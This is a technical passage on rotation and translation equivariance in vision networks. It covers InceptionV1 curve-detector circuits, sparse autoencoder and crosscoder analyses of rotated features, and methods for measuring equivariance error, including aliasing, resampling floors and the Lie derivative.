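The fifteen texture-contrast neurons belong to an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, which builds oriented features from unoriented ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines their weights to check whether they instead inherit their orientation from oriented inputs. The strongest inputs fall into two clusters shared by all the detectors, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. The article then approximates the weights with two components, each combining a non-negative mixture of input channels with a spatial pattern of positive and negative weights. On artificial textures, one mixture responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies,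 and neither depended much on orientation.

The two spatial patterns are nearly opposite, so we can write a detector's input approximately as

Σₚ s(p) [h(p) − l(p)],

where h and l are the fine-texture and coarse-texture responses at position p, and s is positive on one side and negative on the other. Rotating the image by 90° moves the values of h and l to new positions but hardly changes them. A second detector with the pattern s rotated by 90° therefore gives the output that the first one gave before.

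This circuit may look unusually tidy in InceptionV1 because a narrow layer between the third and fourth layers already forces the weights into a similar form. However, the article recovers similar components from other networks, including some without this bottleneck. It also finds individual detectors of this type in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always 29% to 33% of the way through the network. One exception to the scheme is an input neuron that has its own left-right structure, but the detector appears to use it simply as another source of high-frequency signal.

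An equivariant-to-invariant circuit combines rotated copies of a feature into one feature that responds about the same at any rotation. For example, the network combines contrast detectors for green next to purple into a detector for a purple spot surrounded by green. Green is on the left at the spot's left edge and on the right at its right edge, so the spot detector can give each contrast detector a positive weight on the side where its pattern belongs. Rotating the image only changes which contrast detector supplies which term of the sum, so the total stays about the same.

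In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, both sides have orientations. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four later curve detectors, each set spaced at 90°. Each later detector receives positive weights from the early detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. Both sets of weights lie along the curve's tangent and rotate with it. If we number the orientations from 0 to 3 and write W(i → j) for the grid of weights from early detector i to later detector j, the pattern is

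W(i+1 → j+1) = R W(i → j),

where R rotates a grid by 90° and the numbering starts again after 3. The sixteen grids then follow from four. A group convolutional network enforces this equation, while InceptionV1 satisfies it approximately without being made to.

Olah and colleagues chose these detectors because they have clean weights and even spacing, and they warn that others have more complicated connections. The example shows that training can produce such a circuit, but not how closely a typical layer follows the equation. *An Overview of Early Vision* partly guards against selective examples by letting readers open any neuron and see its 50 strongest connections to each neighbouring layer.

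Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of the curve detectors by building a small network by hand, using the principles they had inferred from InceptionV1's weights. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, over a range of orientations and radii. These principles are therefore enough to produce this behaviour, although drawn curves are much simpler than photographs.

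### Testing the curve detectors

The evidence of what neurons do is strongest for the ten curve detectors. In the 2020 article, Cammarata and colleagues first tested whether these neurons detect curves. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images without looking at the activations. He used four groups: curves near the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect versions of such curves, curves more than 45° away from it, and images without a curve. The images covered the whole range of activations. The groups separated clearly, and curves produced the strongest responses.

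However, the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level by its frequency to estimate how much that level contributes to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of this output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Visualising the inputs often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which supports labelling errors as an explanation, but the 55% figure doesn't show how much of the remainder they account for. The labelling also covered only one neuron.

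To test the family, the researchers rotated natural images that excited its members and recorded the responses of all ten neurons. Each neuron had a bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation, and as one stopped responding, another started. The researchers then drew artificial curves to vary orientation and curvature separately. These drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average on the dataset. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. Tighter curves excited a neuron over a wider range of orientations, as one would expect, since they contain more directions.

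Other results show that the copies don't form an ideal ring. Some barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth response curves hide considerable irregularity. The ten orientations also leave two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller gaps on the other. Additional neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps. When a curve rotates into a gap, the response can't simply pass to the next of the ten neurons, so the cyclic shift fails there.

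The curve detectors become more selective with depth. In the third and fourth layers, they respond to curves at their preferred orientation and, more weakly, to curves turned by 180°. By the fifth layer, this weaker response has disappeared. The researchers think that the apparent curve detectors in the sixth layer actually detect particular objects, such as the rims of cups seen at an angle.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the family in a week, but reaching this level of detail took months, for ten neurons out of 1,056. They add that a family's basic function is often clear at a glance, but finding the gaps and the echoes required closer study.

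### A network forced to have rotated copies

Researchers who sort neurons by eye may see the families they expect. To check for this, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If curve detectors and similar families are useful to a network that classifies photographs, they should also appear among the forced copies.

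In the layer corresponding to InceptionV1's fifth layer, the researchers found counterparts of many large families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp curves that stick out, and fur that parts in a particular direction. They describe this as a successful prediction, and it makes it less likely that the original families came from sorting features to fit a hoped-for pattern.

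The constraint guarantees that every feature in the first half comes in 16 orientations, so the experiment can test which features form but not whether they form in families. The researchers also judged the resemblance by eye. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", which they attributed to not trying to tune it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether forced symmetry helps or harms classification, but it suggests that the features don't depend on good accuracy, at least in the early layers.

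### Features spread over several neurons

All of this work analyzes individual neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. If so, a combination of neurons may represent a transformed copy of a feature even when no single neuron does.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations. It applies the idea of sparse coding to a layer's activations instead of image patches, approximating the activations at each position by a sum of learned directions, called features. A penalty keeps most of the features' coefficients at zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, using 5 billion activations for each. In the fifth layer, Gorton used only the branch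 with 5 × 5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are, and allowed eight times as many features as neurons.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to several of the orientations that had no curve neuron. Gorton also examined one of the neurons that respond to two orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was at least partly a failure of the autoencoder.

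A layer can therefore represent orientations more evenly than the gaps among its neurons suggest, just as a swap of two channels can look like a sign change in other coordinates. A test that only allows neurons to swap places would then overestimate the equivariance error. Gorton presents these features as examples and doesn't count them systematically. In later experiments on the whole fifth layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so autoencoders trained on one branch will miss some features.

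Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for rotated features in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-labelled features from three transformers. In the second layer of one of them, each curve feature responded to a specific angle, and together the features covered the full circle. In the first layer, one feature detects L-shaped corners only when they are well aligned with the patch grid, and misses corners that are split between patches. So a network can contain rotated copies of a feature and still respond inconsistently to small shifts.

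The number of copies an autoencoder finds depends partly on how many features the autoencoder has. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which needs only two dimensions. Autoencoders with more features divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the benefit of adding features levelled off only after dozens.

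To see why, suppose only one feature may be active at a time, and a point on a circle of radius 1 lies at an angle δ from the nearest feature's direction. The best approximation along that direction leaves a squared error of sin²δ. With four evenly spaced features, the largest δ is 45° and the largest error is 0.5. With eight features, the largest error is about 0.15, and with 24 it is about 0.02. The analyst would count 4, 8 or 24 rotated copies, even though the circle is the same in each case.

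Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real networks. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra features levelled off early and the autoencoders did not divide the shape into ever smaller pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds this kind of division for concepts such as years and days of the week, with each feature responding to a limited region. Gorton's additional curve features are therefore good evidence that the layer represents the missing orientations, but their number is not a reliable count of the network's separate detectors.

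### Searching for symmetric families automatically

An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't show which of its features are rotated or mirrored copies of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built these transformations into the training to avoid sorting the features by hand. The method uses 32 versions of each image, 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and 16 reflected versions. The crosscoder learns to take the layer's activations on the original image and predict the layer's activations at the corresponding position in all 32 versions.

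Each feature therefore has a long vector made of 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. We can illustrate this with only four rotations. If a feature's blocks are (A, B, C, D), then A describes the layer's activations when the pattern is in its original orientation, B when it has been turned by 90°, and so on. A feature with the blocks (B, C, D, A) responds to the same pattern a quarter-turn further on. To compare features i and j, Gorton tries every transformation g and keeps the best match,

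Sᵢⱼ = max cos(fᵢ, g·fⱼ),

where g rearranges the blocks and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The blocks also show when a single feature repeats. The sequence (A, B, A, B) repeats after a half-turn. In InceptionV1's fifth layer, curve features repeated only after a full turn, while a line feature repeated after 180°, in agreement with the manual catalogue.

Gorton then drew a map of the features that places similar ones close together. They formed clusters that largely matched the families from 2020, and the clusters were more distinct than on a similar map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is partly because the two maps measure similarity differently. The crosscoder's map ignores rotation and reflection, so copies of a feature are bound to lie close together, while the other map uses plain cosine similarity, which keeps them apart.

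Matching blocks are also limited evidence of equivariance. If pattern q is pattern p turned by 90°, then turning q by another 90° gives the same image as turning p by 180°. The layer has the same activations for identical images, whatever its weights, so the blocks of the two features will match after a shift. The result depends on the network only in that its activations on the original images must distinguish p from q well enough for the crosscoder to learn a feature for each. The method can therefore replace much of the manual work of grouping features, but other tests are needed to measure how accurately a layer follows the symmetry or to check whether its weights rotate too.

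### One block for every orientation

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) questions whether the curve detectors should count as separate features. Its block-sparse featurizers replace the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. They approximate an activation as a sum of terms z_g D_g, where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g lists the coordinates within that block. Only the blocks whose z_g has the largest norm stay active. The norm shows how strongly a feature is present, and the coordinates show which version of it is present.

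On artificial data made by adding up known shapes such as lines, circles and spheres, three versions of this method recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The test favoured the method because the data matched its assumption that activations are sums of such shapes.

InceptionV1's curves provide a test on a real network. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that was active for curves of every orientation. They rotated a drawn curve through 360° and split the block's contribution into Fourier modes, which also works for the outputs of a ring of filters. Mode n completes n cycles during a full turn of the curve. The first three modes contained 89% of the variance. As a control, they kept only mode 1 of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength and passed the result through the same block.

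| Share of variance (%) | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Part captured by the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control with mode 1 and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The control rules out noise as the source of the higher modes, but it doesn't rule out a family of separate detectors. Any neuron that responds to a limited range of orientations has higher modes in its response. For example, if each detector's response were the positive part of cos(θ − θᵢ), where θᵢ is its preferred orientation, about 84% of the variance would be in mode 1 and 15% in mode 2. Narrower responses would put more into the higher modes. The table is therefore compatible with both descriptions, and the main argument for a single block is that it replaces many sparse features and has no gaps between orientations.

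Fel and colleagues also suggest that some of the families in the 2020 catalogue repeat after 180° because their neurons respond to the second mode of the curve representation. Mode 2 is the same for a curve and its half-turned copy, which have the same tangent direction, so it could account for the echoes in earlier curve detectors. But the families that Olah and colleagues list as repeating after 180° are mainly line and edge detectors, and a line detector repeats after a half-turn because a line does. Confirming the explanation would require tracing the weights from the second mode to particular neurons.

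In the block's description of the hidden action, rotating the image changes the phase of each mode, as in the Fourier description of a ring, instead of moving activity along a list of copies. This description always fits the responses to a single drawn curve, because any response that repeats after a full turn can be split into modes. It is evidence of equivariance only if the same phase changes also predict the responses to other curves, with different radii, colours and backgrounds.

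## Measuring equivariance error at the output

Rotated and mirrored features show that a trained network has some symmetry, but they don't show how closely its output follows that symmetry. The output is the easiest place to measure this, because the experimenter usually knows how it should change. The basic procedure is to transform each test image x by g, compare the network's output f(g·x) with the expected output g·f(x), and average the difference over images and transformations. For a classifier, the expected output is f(x).

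### Choices in the procedure

Measuring equivariance error starts with choosing a transformation and its range. Gruver and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift means something different at each image resolution, so expressing shifts as fractions of the image's width allows a fairer comparison between networks. The transformation applied to the output must also match the output's resolution. If a segmentation map is an eighth as wide as the image, shifting the image by 8 pixels should shift the map by one pixel.

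Next comes the distance between the two outputs. The absolute equivariance error is

‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖,

and the relative error divides this by ‖g·f(x)‖. *REViT-v2* (2026) uses an absolute error, the mean absolute difference, while *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) uses a normalised squared error. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles the absolute error but leaves the relative error unchanged. If the two outputs have the same length but are at right angles, as (3, 0) and (0, 3) are, the relative error is √2, or about 1.41.

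Normalising for output size takes more care. If each of the N output values is wrong by e, the difference has length e√N. Dividing by √N gives e, but dividing by N gives e/√N, which makes larger outputs look more equivariant. The formula printed in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) divides by N. When Gruver and colleagues compared layers of different sizes, the choice between N and √N greatly changed how much each layer seemed to contribute to the error.

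The measured error also depends on the choice of images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) tested networks that blur their feature maps before shrinking them. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time when test images were embedded at a different size from the training images. An error measured on typical images may therefore understate the error on unusual ones.

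The error needs a baseline, such as the error of the same network with random weights. *REViT-v2* uses this baseline to isolate the equivariance that comes from the network's design.

### Measures for classifiers

Prediction consistency, which Zhang used in 2019, is the share of cases in which two randomly shifted versions of an image receive the same label:

average of 1[ŷ(Tₐx) = ŷ(T_b x)].

Here Tₐ and T_b are the shifts, ŷ is the most probable class, and the bracket equals 1 if the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. A VGG network that Zhang trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images had a consistency of 88.1%. Stable predictions score well whether they are right or wrong. A loss of confidence that doesn't change the top class has no effect on the score, while a tiny change in probability counts as a complete failure if it switches the top class.

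A measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes all the class probabilities into account. For probabilities p and q, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c/q_c),

summed over the classes c. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, add up D(p(x)‖p(g·x)) over images and transformations. Dividing by the number of terms keeps the result from growing with the dataset. This error rewards stable confidence and is especially large when a likely class becomes almost impossible.

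Moskalev and colleagues also define a stricter error, ½‖f(x) − f(g·x)‖², on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits (2, 0) and (5, 3), for example, both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the KL error is 0 but the logit error is 9.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more general measure, the G-empirical equivariance deviation (G-EED). For a finite group G and a set of images D, it is

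E(f, G) = (1/|D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(g·x), g·f̂(x)),

where m is a distance of the experimenter's choice. The function f̂(x) is the average of f(h·x) over every transformation h in G that is supposed to have no effect on the output.

If the output should be invariant, f̂ averages the outputs for all transformed versions of an image, and G-EED measures how far the individual outputs are from this average. It therefore doesn't matter which version counts as the original. If the output is a segmentation map and G consists of quarter-turns, only the identity should leave the output unchanged, so f̂ = f and G-EED is an ordinary equivariance error. For a network that predicts the orientation of a line, an intermediate case, a half-turn should also leave the output unchanged, so f̂ averages the outputs for the image and its half-turned copy.

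For class probabilities, Kvinge and colleagues use the KL divergence as m. For the features just before the classifier, they use a Euclidean distance or cosine similarity and divide it by M, its average value for different images. Without this normalisation, multiplying the features by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights by 10 would increase the Euclidean version tenfold without changing the function the network computes.

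The next table shows these measures for three hypothetical two-class networks, using one image and its mirrored copy. The absolute and relative errors use Euclidean length.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, original image | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Probabilities, mirrored image | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0 |
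| Relative error | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Prediction consistency | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| KL error | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0 |
| G-EED with KL divergence | 0.06 | 0.0008 | 0 |

Network B has the worst consistency, but network A is worst on every other measure. Network C has a perfect score on every measure, as it would if it output 0.70 and 0.30 for every image.

### Why a constant function scores perfectly

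If a network f outputs the same value for every image, the distance between f(g·x) and f(x) is zero for any transformation g and any distance metric. Similarly, a segmentation network that labels every pixel "background" is perfectly equivariant to rotation. Low error is therefore useful only if the network also responds to differences between images.

Real networks can come close to this case. Kvinge and colleagues found that the class probabilities of untrained networks were more invariant than those of trained ones, probably because untrained networks respond weakly to any input. Training a network to be invariant can also make it less sensitive in general. Moskalev and colleagues trained a small network on rotated digits and then added the logit error to its training objective. The error fell from 98.6 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.9%. They also proved that, in a linear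 network, minimising this error cannot increase the largest factor by which the weights amplify an input.

The average distance between the outputs for different images is a better denominator for the error than the length of the output. Suppose f(x) = c + εh(x), where c is fixed and nonzero, h varies between images and ε is small. The difference between f(g·x) and f(x) shrinks with ε, but the length of f(x) stays close to that of c, so dividing by it gives an error that also approaches zero. The average distance between outputs shrinks with ε too, so ε cancels. If f is exactly constant, the ratio is 0/0, which at least alerts the experimenter that the output doesn't vary.

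Accuracy should be reported alongside the error but can't replace it. The network with 94.0% accuracy and a logit error of 98.6 was almost as accurate as one with built-in invariance, which had 94.6% accuracy and an error of zero.

### Aliasing and fractional shifts

A grid with 8 samples across an image can represent waves of up to 4 cycles per image width. The samples of a faster wave match those of a slower one. To find the slower wave's frequency, Gruver and colleagues divide the true frequency by the sampling rate and take the remainder, then subtract the sampling rate if the remainder is more than half of it. At a sampling rate of 8, frequency 5 therefore appears as 5 − 8 = −3. At the first four sampling points, cos(2π·5x) and cos(2π·3x) both have the values 1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The minus sign means that as the original wave moves, the slower wave moves in the opposite direction.

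Shifting a wave of frequency n by a distance b changes its phase by −nb cycles. For the true wave of frequency 5, this is −5b. But if we sample the wave before shifting it, we shift a wave of frequency −3 instead, and the phase changes by +3b. Moving a wave of frequency 5 by −0.6b would change its phase by the same amount (−5 × −0.6b = 3b), so the component moves 60% of the intended distance in the wrong direction.

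An equivariance test compares shifting before sampling with shifting after sampling. Shifting before changes the phase by −5b cycles and shifting after changes it by +3b, so the results differ by 8b cycles. The sampling points are 1/8 apart, so if b is a whole number of spacings, 8b is a whole number of cycles and the two waves coincide. If b is half a spacing, or 1/16, the waves differ by half a cycle and have opposite signs. At x = 0, one is −0.38 and the other is 0.38. The relative error for this component is 2|sin(8πb)|, which is zero at every whole spacing and largest halfway between.

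The same holds at other frequencies because a frequency and its alias always differ by a multiple of the sampling rate. Whole-sample shifts therefore miss this error completely. (Gruver and colleagues' aliasing theorem gives the corresponding error for infinitesimal shifts.)

The length of a whole-sample shift in input pixels depends on the layer. After a convolution with stride 2, a shift of one input pixel is half a sample on the new grid, so among whole-pixel shifts only the odd ones reveal aliasing from the stride. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports accuracy peaks exactly where the shift matches the pooling stride, so a test that used only those shifts would overestimate the network's invariance.

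Activation functions also cause aliasing, which whole-pixel shifts can't detect at full resolution. For example, applying ReLU to a wave of frequency 3 adds waves of other frequencies, including 6, which appears as −2 at a sampling rate of 8. But ReLU acts on each value separately, so shifting the values by whole pixels before or after ReLU gives the same result.

### Integer and fractional translation metrics

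Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, defined a metric for each kind of shift. They were studying image generators, in which fine details such as hair sometimes stayed at fixed pixel positions while the face moved. Their integer metric, EQ-T, compares the image that the network generates from a shifted input with a shifted copy of the original output:

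EQ-T = 10 log₁₀(I²/mean squared error).

The result is in decibels, and I is the range of pixel values, which is 2 because the values run from −1 to 1. The shifts are random whole numbers of pixels, up to an eighth of the image's width in each direction, and the comparison covers only the region that is valid in both images. A higher score is better, and each additional 20 dB means the typical error is one tenth as large. One version of the older generator, StyleGAN2, scored 16.2 dB, an error of about 15% of the pixel range. The redesigned StyleGAN3-T scored 63.0 dB, or about 0.07%.

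For the fractional metric, EQ-T_frac, Karras and colleagues draw the shifts from a continuous range of the same width. They can shift the generator's input exactly because it consists of waves given by a formula. To shift the output, they have to estimate values between pixels, and they do this with Lanczos resampling, a weighted average of nearby pixels. They exclude pixels so close to the border that the resampling filter would reach outside the image.

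EQ-T and its fractional-shift counterpart, EQ-T_frac, agreed reasonably well up to about 40 dB, but EQ-T_frac never rose above 50 dB. A fractional shift of a pixel image has no single correct result, because every resampling filter trades off blur, ringing and aliasing, and the trade-off in the generator may differ from the one in the test. Karras and colleagues therefore kept EQ-T as their main metric and used EQ-T_frac to check that their generators also handled fractional shifts.

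The difference can be large in classifiers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports prediction consistency for three versions of a small transformer:

| Version | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Built for whole-pixel shifts | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Built to avoid aliasing | 99.2% | 98.7% |

On whole-pixel shifts alone, the second version looks best. Half-pixel shifts reveal that much of its advantage over the standard version disappears between pixels.

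### Errors that come from the test

Shifting an image leaves a gap on one side. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Zhang filled it by wrapping around the pixels that left on the other side. For ImageNet, Zhang took shifted crops from larger images. Wrapping preserves every pixel but creates an artificial seam, while cropping brings in new content, as a moving camera would. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a realistic one-pixel shift could still fool models designed for wrap-around shifts 11% of the time, so results from the two methods are not interchangeable. Gruver and colleagues fill gaps by reflecting the image at its border.

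Rotating a square image by 30° leaves empty corners, which a network can use to detect the rotation. Edixhoven and colleagues set every pixel outside the largest inscribed circle to zero, in both training and testing. This removes about 21% of the image's area, so it works best when the object is in the middle.

**Interpolation.** Most rotations and all fractional shifts require new pixel values. Bilinear interpolation computes them by averaging neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image. A half-pixel shift, for example, turns the finest pattern, 1, −1, 1, −1, into zeros. The network then receives an image that is blurred as well as shifted. Nearest-neighbour interpolation avoids the averaging but moves pixels by uneven amounts. Edixhoven and colleagues chose bilinear interpolation because nearest-neighbour interpolation also affected accuracy.

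Rotation adds another problem because the frequencies that a square pixel grid can represent form a square, which a 45° rotation turns into a diamond. The diamond's corners extend beyond what the grid can represent, and the grid's highest diagonal frequencies fall outside the diamond. Karras and colleagues filter both images in their rotation metric so that they contain the same frequencies, and they don't expect accurate results above about 40 dB.

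**Image size and stride.** Quarter-turns need no interpolation, but a layer that skips pixels can still break equivariance. For example, if a layer pools a row of five pixels in blocks of two, it ignores the last pixel. A half-turn moves that pixel to the front, so the layer now ignores a different part of the image. For exact equivariance to quarter-turns, Edixhoven and colleagues require that

(i − k) mod s = 0

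in every layer, where i is the width of the layer's input, k the width of the filter and s the stride. With k = 3 and s = 2, an input width of 33 satisfies the condition and 32 doesn't. They trained a small network with supposedly built-in rotation invariance to distinguish an image from its rotated copy. It succeeded perfectly at 32 × 32 pixels and failed at 33 × 33, as an invariant network should.

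*Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) already noted this effect of stride and image size. The effect also occurs in ordinary networks. The first layer of a standard ResNet has k = 7 and s = 2, so the usual ImageNet width of 224 pixels fails the condition, while 225 satisfies it. An error at quarter-turns may therefore come partly from the image size rather than from what the network has learned.

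Even when all these conditions hold, rounding leaves a very small error. *LithoSAGE* (2026) tests an equivariant network with a quarter-turn and a shift of 0.37 pixels. The quarter-turn error is about the size of rounding error, but fractional shifts leave a larger error because the network works on a grid.

### The resampling floor

In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues measured how much of an apparent equivariance error comes from rotating the image. Without using a network, they compared 128 images of handwritten digits (29 × 29 pixels) with rotated copies. Their score was 1 − CKA. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when the similarities between examples follow the same pattern in both sets.

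The result was exactly zero at quarter-turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at the other angles they tested, which is the resampling floor. They then ran the images through a convolutional layer designed to be equivariant to 16 rotations. Its error at the same angles was 0.00026 to 0.00054, about three times the floor on average. Both errors fell to zero, to five decimal places, on a grid of 113 × 113 pixels, so the coarse grid caused them, not the layer's design.

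An error close to the floor is not evidence that a network has failed to learn a symmetry, and an error a few times larger is at most weak evidence, since a layer can amplify interpolation artifacts. In the same study, the errors of several equivariant models peaked at 0.04 to 0.51 at angles between their exact rotations. These peaks are hundreds of times the floor, so interpolation alone can't explain them. Subtracting the floor from a network's error isn't valid, because the network may amplify or reduce the artifacts.

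The floor must also use the same measure as the network's error. At a rotation of 114.6°, Schlesinger and colleagues found a relative equivariance error of 0.134 in an equivariant model, although CKA was above 0.999. They attribute this error to interpolation. An experimenter who compared it with the CKA floor of 0.0001 would wrongly conclude that the model was far from equivariant.

Raw pixels don't have class probabilities, so a classifier needs a different control. One option is to rotate the image by the test angle and back, then compare the network's output with its output for the untouched image. The object is back in its original orientation, so any difference comes from interpolation and lost corners. Because this control interpolates twice, it will often overestimate the damage from a single rotation.

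### A short protocol

1. State the transformation, its range and the expected action on the output. For shifts, include fractions of a pixel as well as whole pixels.
2. Check (i − k) mod s for every layer that reduces resolution, and adjust the image size if necessary. Then test quarter-turns or mirroring, which need no interpolation.
3. Choose how to fill borders, mask corners and interpolate, and keep these settings the same for every network.
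4. For a classifier, report prediction consistency together with a KL or logit error. For an image or map, report a relative error and how it is normalised.
5. Measure the average distance between outputs for different images, and divide the error by it. Report accuracy too, and repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network.
6. Measure the resampling floor at every angle or fractional shift, using the same measure. If possible, run an exactly equivariant network through the same test and repeat it at a higher resolution.
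7. Plot the error against the angle or shift before averaging. Dips at quarter-turns or at multiples of the stride point to the pixel grid as a source of error.

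## The Lie derivative and local equivariance error

The output tests described so far compare an image with a visibly shifted or rotated copy, so their results depend on the size of the shift or rotation. The Lie derivative avoids this dependence by measuring how fast a function departs from equivariance as the transformation begins. In 2022, Gruver and colleagues used it to define local equivariance error (LEE), a metric they could also break down by network layer.

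### From a rotation to its rate of change

The Lie derivative requires a continuous group, or Lie group, whose transformations can be as small as we like. Rotations by any angle form such a group, as do shifts by any distance. Quarter-turns and mirroring don't, because neither can be made arbitrarily small.

Rotating the plane by a small angle of t radians moves the point (x, y) to about (x − ty, y + tx), so the point's initial velocity is (−y, x). The rule that assigns this velocity to every point is the generator of rotation. Following the velocities for longer turns the plane further, so this one generator produces every rotation. Shifts of an image need two generators, one for each axis.

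Let ρ₁(t) be the action of a rotation by t on the input and ρ₂(t) its action on the output. Gruver and colleagues define a transformed function,

f_t(x) = ρ₂(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(t)x),

which rotates the input, applies f and then undoes the rotation of the output. If f is equivariant, f_t equals f for every t. The Lie derivative Lf(x) is the derivative of f_t(x) with respect to t at t = 0. LEE is its average squared length over a dataset, divided by the number of outputs d:

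LEE(f) = average of ‖Lf(x)‖² / d.

As an example, take f(x, y) = x² + y² + εx, a function of points in the plane whose output should be invariant to rotation, so that ρ₂ does nothing. Rotation preserves x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, but replaces x with x cos t − y sin t. The transformed function is therefore

f_t(x, y) = x² + y² + ε(x cos t − y sin t),

and its derivative at t = 0 is −εy. If ε = 0.1 and the average of y² over the data is 1, the LEE is 0.1² × 1 = 0.01.

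This value is per squared radian. Measuring the angle in degrees would give about 0.000003 for the same function, so the LEEs for rotation and translation have no common scale.

Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, write the Lie derivative as a difference of two terms. For linear actions it is

Lf(x) = J(x)Ax − Bf(x).

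J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and A and B are the generators for inputs and outputs. The first term is the rate at which the output starts to change, and the second is the rate equivariance requires. In the example, B is zero and J is (2x + ε, 2y). Multiplying J by the velocity (−y, x) gives −2xy − εy + 2xy, which is again −εy.

### Computing it

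Automatic differentiation, the technique that software uses to train networks, finds the derivative of a whole program by applying the chain rule to each operation. For rotation, the computation has three steps:

1. Write a function of a single number θ that rotates the image by θ and runs the network. If the output is itself an image or a feature map, the function then rotates it by −θ.
2. Compute the derivative of this function at θ = 0. This combines the rate at which each pixel changes as the image starts to turn with the network's response to those changes, without writing out the full Jacobian.
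3. Square the resulting numbers and average them over outputs and images.

Since θ stays at zero, the network never receives a blurred image or one with empty corners. LEE has fewer settings than a test with finite shifts, but its result still depends on the interpolation method. Bilinear interpolation joins neighbouring pixel values with straight lines, so the slope can change abruptly at a pixel. In the row 1, −1, 1, −1, the slope at the third pixel is 2 on its left and −2 on its right.

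We can relate LEE to such a test when the output should be invariant. If we rotate an image by two small random angles with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared difference between the two outputs is about 2σ²‖Lf‖². In the example, a standard deviation of 0.1 radians gives an average of about 0.0002. Gruver and colleagues note that training methods that penalise such differences therefore also penalise the Lie derivative.

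### Dividing the error among layers

To split the error between two layers, h followed by f, we insert a transformation and its inverse between them. If ρ₂ is now the action on the hidden layer and ρ₃ the action on the output, then

ρ₃(t)⁻¹ f(h(ρ₁(t)x)) = ρ₃(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₂(t) ρ₂(t)⁻¹ h(ρ₁(t)x)) = f_t(h_t(x)).

Each layer now has its own transformed function. Differentiating at t = 0 with the ordinary chain rule gives

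L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J_f (Lh)(x),

where J_f is the Jacobian of f at h(x). The first term is the error that f introduces, and the second is the error from h after f has amplified or reduced it. Repeating the step for a network of N layers gives a sum C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N, in which Cᵢ is the error introduced by layer i and carried through all the later layers. Every Cᵢ is a rate of change of the final output, so layers of different sizes need no separate normalisation.

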